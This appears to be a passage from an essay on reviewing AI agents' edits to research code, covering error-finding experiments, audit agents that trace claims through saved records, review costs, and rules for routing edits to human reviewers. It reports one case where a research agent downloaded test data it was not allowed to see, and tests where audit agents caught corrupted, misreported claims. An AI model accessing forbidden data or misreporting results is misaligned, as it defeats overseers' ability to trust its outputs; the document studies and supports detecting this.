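| Time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
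| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could affect the study's claims. Human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as AI-assisted teams. The difference was clear after adjusting for team characteristics (p = 0.006) but borderline without adjustment (p = 0.049), and the number of errors found varied greatly between teams. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of minor errors they found.

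Across all three groups, teams missed about 85% of the errors the organisers knew about. Yet nearly all the human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced the published numbers. This is to be expected, because the published numbers came from the code with the errors in it. Reproducing a result is therefore little evidence that a team has found what is wrong with it.

The 2024 experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window, so the 37% is not a reliable estimate for current agents. The 85% may also be too pessimistic for reviewing a repair, because these teams had to search entire packages for the authors' mistakes, whereas a reviewer with a diff can start from a few changed lines. But the participants knew they were looking for errors, and a busy reviewer may assume there are none.

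### Tests of audit agents

Newer agents may be more useful as reviewers. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out long research projects and saves a record after every step. Separate audit agents can search these records and the code to answer questions or trace a claim to its source. By default, the audit agents have no tools for writing or editing files. When they need to rerun an analysis, they get read-only access to the original code and save their work in another folder.

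The team took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars and corrupted 25 of them, for example by inflating a number or removing a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. With the full records, an auditor using GPT-5.6-Sol identified the corrupted claims with an F1 score of 0.965 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged claims that were corrupted, with recall, the share of corrupted claims that the auditor flagged.

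With only the report, the auditors' score fell to 0.268. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, because half of the claims were corrupted. The auditors could also answer "uncertain", so they probably scored low because they flagged few claims, not because they did worse than guessing. In either case, they scored much higher when they had the records.

There would be more false alarms in ordinary use, where fewer claims are wrong. If precision and recall were both 0.965 in the test, the auditor wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the sound claims. If only 5% of claims were corrupted, its precision would fall to:

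```
(0.05 * 0.965) / (0.05 * 0.965 + 0.95 * 0.035) = 0.59
```

About four in ten flags would then be false alarms, which is still manageable if a person can check each one quickly.

How the records were organised also mattered. The same auditors did worse with records from two other research systems. In one case, a report had raised the data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it.

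All of these corruptions were in the report, while the records still held the correct information. The test is therefore good evidence that auditors can catch misreporting, such as a report of 0.5 when the run printed 2, but much weaker evidence that they can catch wrong edits. If the edited survey script printed 0.5, the log and the report would match, and the auditor would have to notice that the script handled "no answer" wrongly.

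In a second experiment, eight people had an hour to find errors in an AI-generated paper. The team had inserted 36 errors into it. Four people had the paper and code but could not use AI. The other four also had the saved records and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
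| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The second group found only about a tenth of the 36 inserted errors, but that was 14 times as many as the first group found. With four people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of the audit agent from that of the records, because one group had both and the other had neither. Reports that didn't match an inserted error may still have been right, since the paper could have had other faults.

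These results seem to conflict with the 2024 experiment, in which people with AI found fewer major errors. The models had improved greatly in between, and the audit agents had a complete record of the work. The tasks also differed, and comparing a paper's claims with a record is probably easier for an agent than spotting a bad analytical choice in someone else's code.

The audit agents also found that one project had used predictions the research agent got by downloading test data it was not allowed to see. An audit agent traced the predictions to the round in which the download happened. Queen and colleagues went back to the state saved at the end of the previous round and continued with stricter controls. Checking the output alone would probably not have revealed the problem, because leaked test data usually make results look better.

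### The cost of review

Agents can produce edits much faster than people can check them. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to use AI to double their output of code changes. They nearly reached the target after ten months. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and automated review soon covered more changes than human review did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

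The company didn't have to reverse or fix a larger share of changes afterwards. This is mildly reassuring for ordinary software, where many faults eventually cause a visible problem, but less so for research code, where a wrong estimate can look plausible and nobody will fix it if they don't know it is wrong.

Reproducing a study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals, according to Brodeur and Valenta's team. At that price, having people reproduce Xu and Yang's 251 usable packages would cost about $92,000. Their workflow took a median of less than ten minutes per package. Reading a diff and a few log entries should cost far less than a full reproduction, but it could still take longer than the repair.

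*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace people in reviewing AI-written code, because people reading a diff are poorly placed to catch an agent's errors and can't keep up. The teams in the 2024 experiment did miss many errors, which gives some support to the first reason. But the teams that handed most of the work to AI missed even more, and the people in the later study did better with an audit agent than without one. These results support giving human reviewers better tools.

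Some questions also can't be settled from the code. In one of Queen's projects, an agent had to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from a shared ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as one family. The code would run, but a biologist would see at once that the grouping made no sense.

AI reviewers can create extra work too. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted only 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions also added more code and complexity than the human ones. When a repair should stay minimal, it is better to have the AI reviewer list problems without rewriting the script.

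### Which edits need a person

One solution is to approve low-risk changes automatically and send the rest to human reviewers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that does this for software. Each change must pass safety checks, a risk-score threshold and a language model's review, and a change that fails any of these goes to a person. By default, only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk scores can be approved without human review. Some code is excluded from automatic approval, including code subject to US financial-reporting law.

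A risk score trained on ordinary software might not suit research code, where changing one character can change an estimate. A better rule is to let an edit pass automatically only if a program can confirm the specific fact that makes it harmless:

| Edit | Passes automatically if |
|---|---|
| Corrected path | The script reads a file whose hash matches the deposited one, and the package has no other version of that file |
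| Added line that saves output | Every result, including standard errors and sample sizes, is the same with and without the line |
| Installed package | Its version is the one the authors recorded |
| Replaced function | The old function still runs somewhere, and both give the same output on the deposited data |

A person who knows the analysis should check any edit that doesn't meet its condition, along with everything that belongs at the top of the change log, including unexpected changes in a result, guesses and deleted code. They should also check any edit to the standard errors and any edit made after the agent saw the published result. In the survey script, the corrected path would pass, but a person would need to check the replacement for `clean_answers()` unless the old version of `surveyclean` still ran somewhere.

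The reviewer should judge these edits before finding out whether the result matches the paper. Otherwise a match could make a doubtful edit seem reasonable, and the review would be circular in the same way as the automatic comparison. For the survey script, the reviewer would decide whether a person who didn't answer should count as zero before looking at the two numbers.

Automatically approved edits also need occasional checking by hand, because a faulty rule can approve the same mistake many times. Suppose a reviewer examines 60 randomly chosen edits that passed automatically and finds nothing wrong. If 5% of such edits were wrong, the chance of finding no wrong edits would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the true rate is probably below 5%. If the reviewer finds a wrong edit, the team should correct the rule that approved it and recheck every package where that rule was used.
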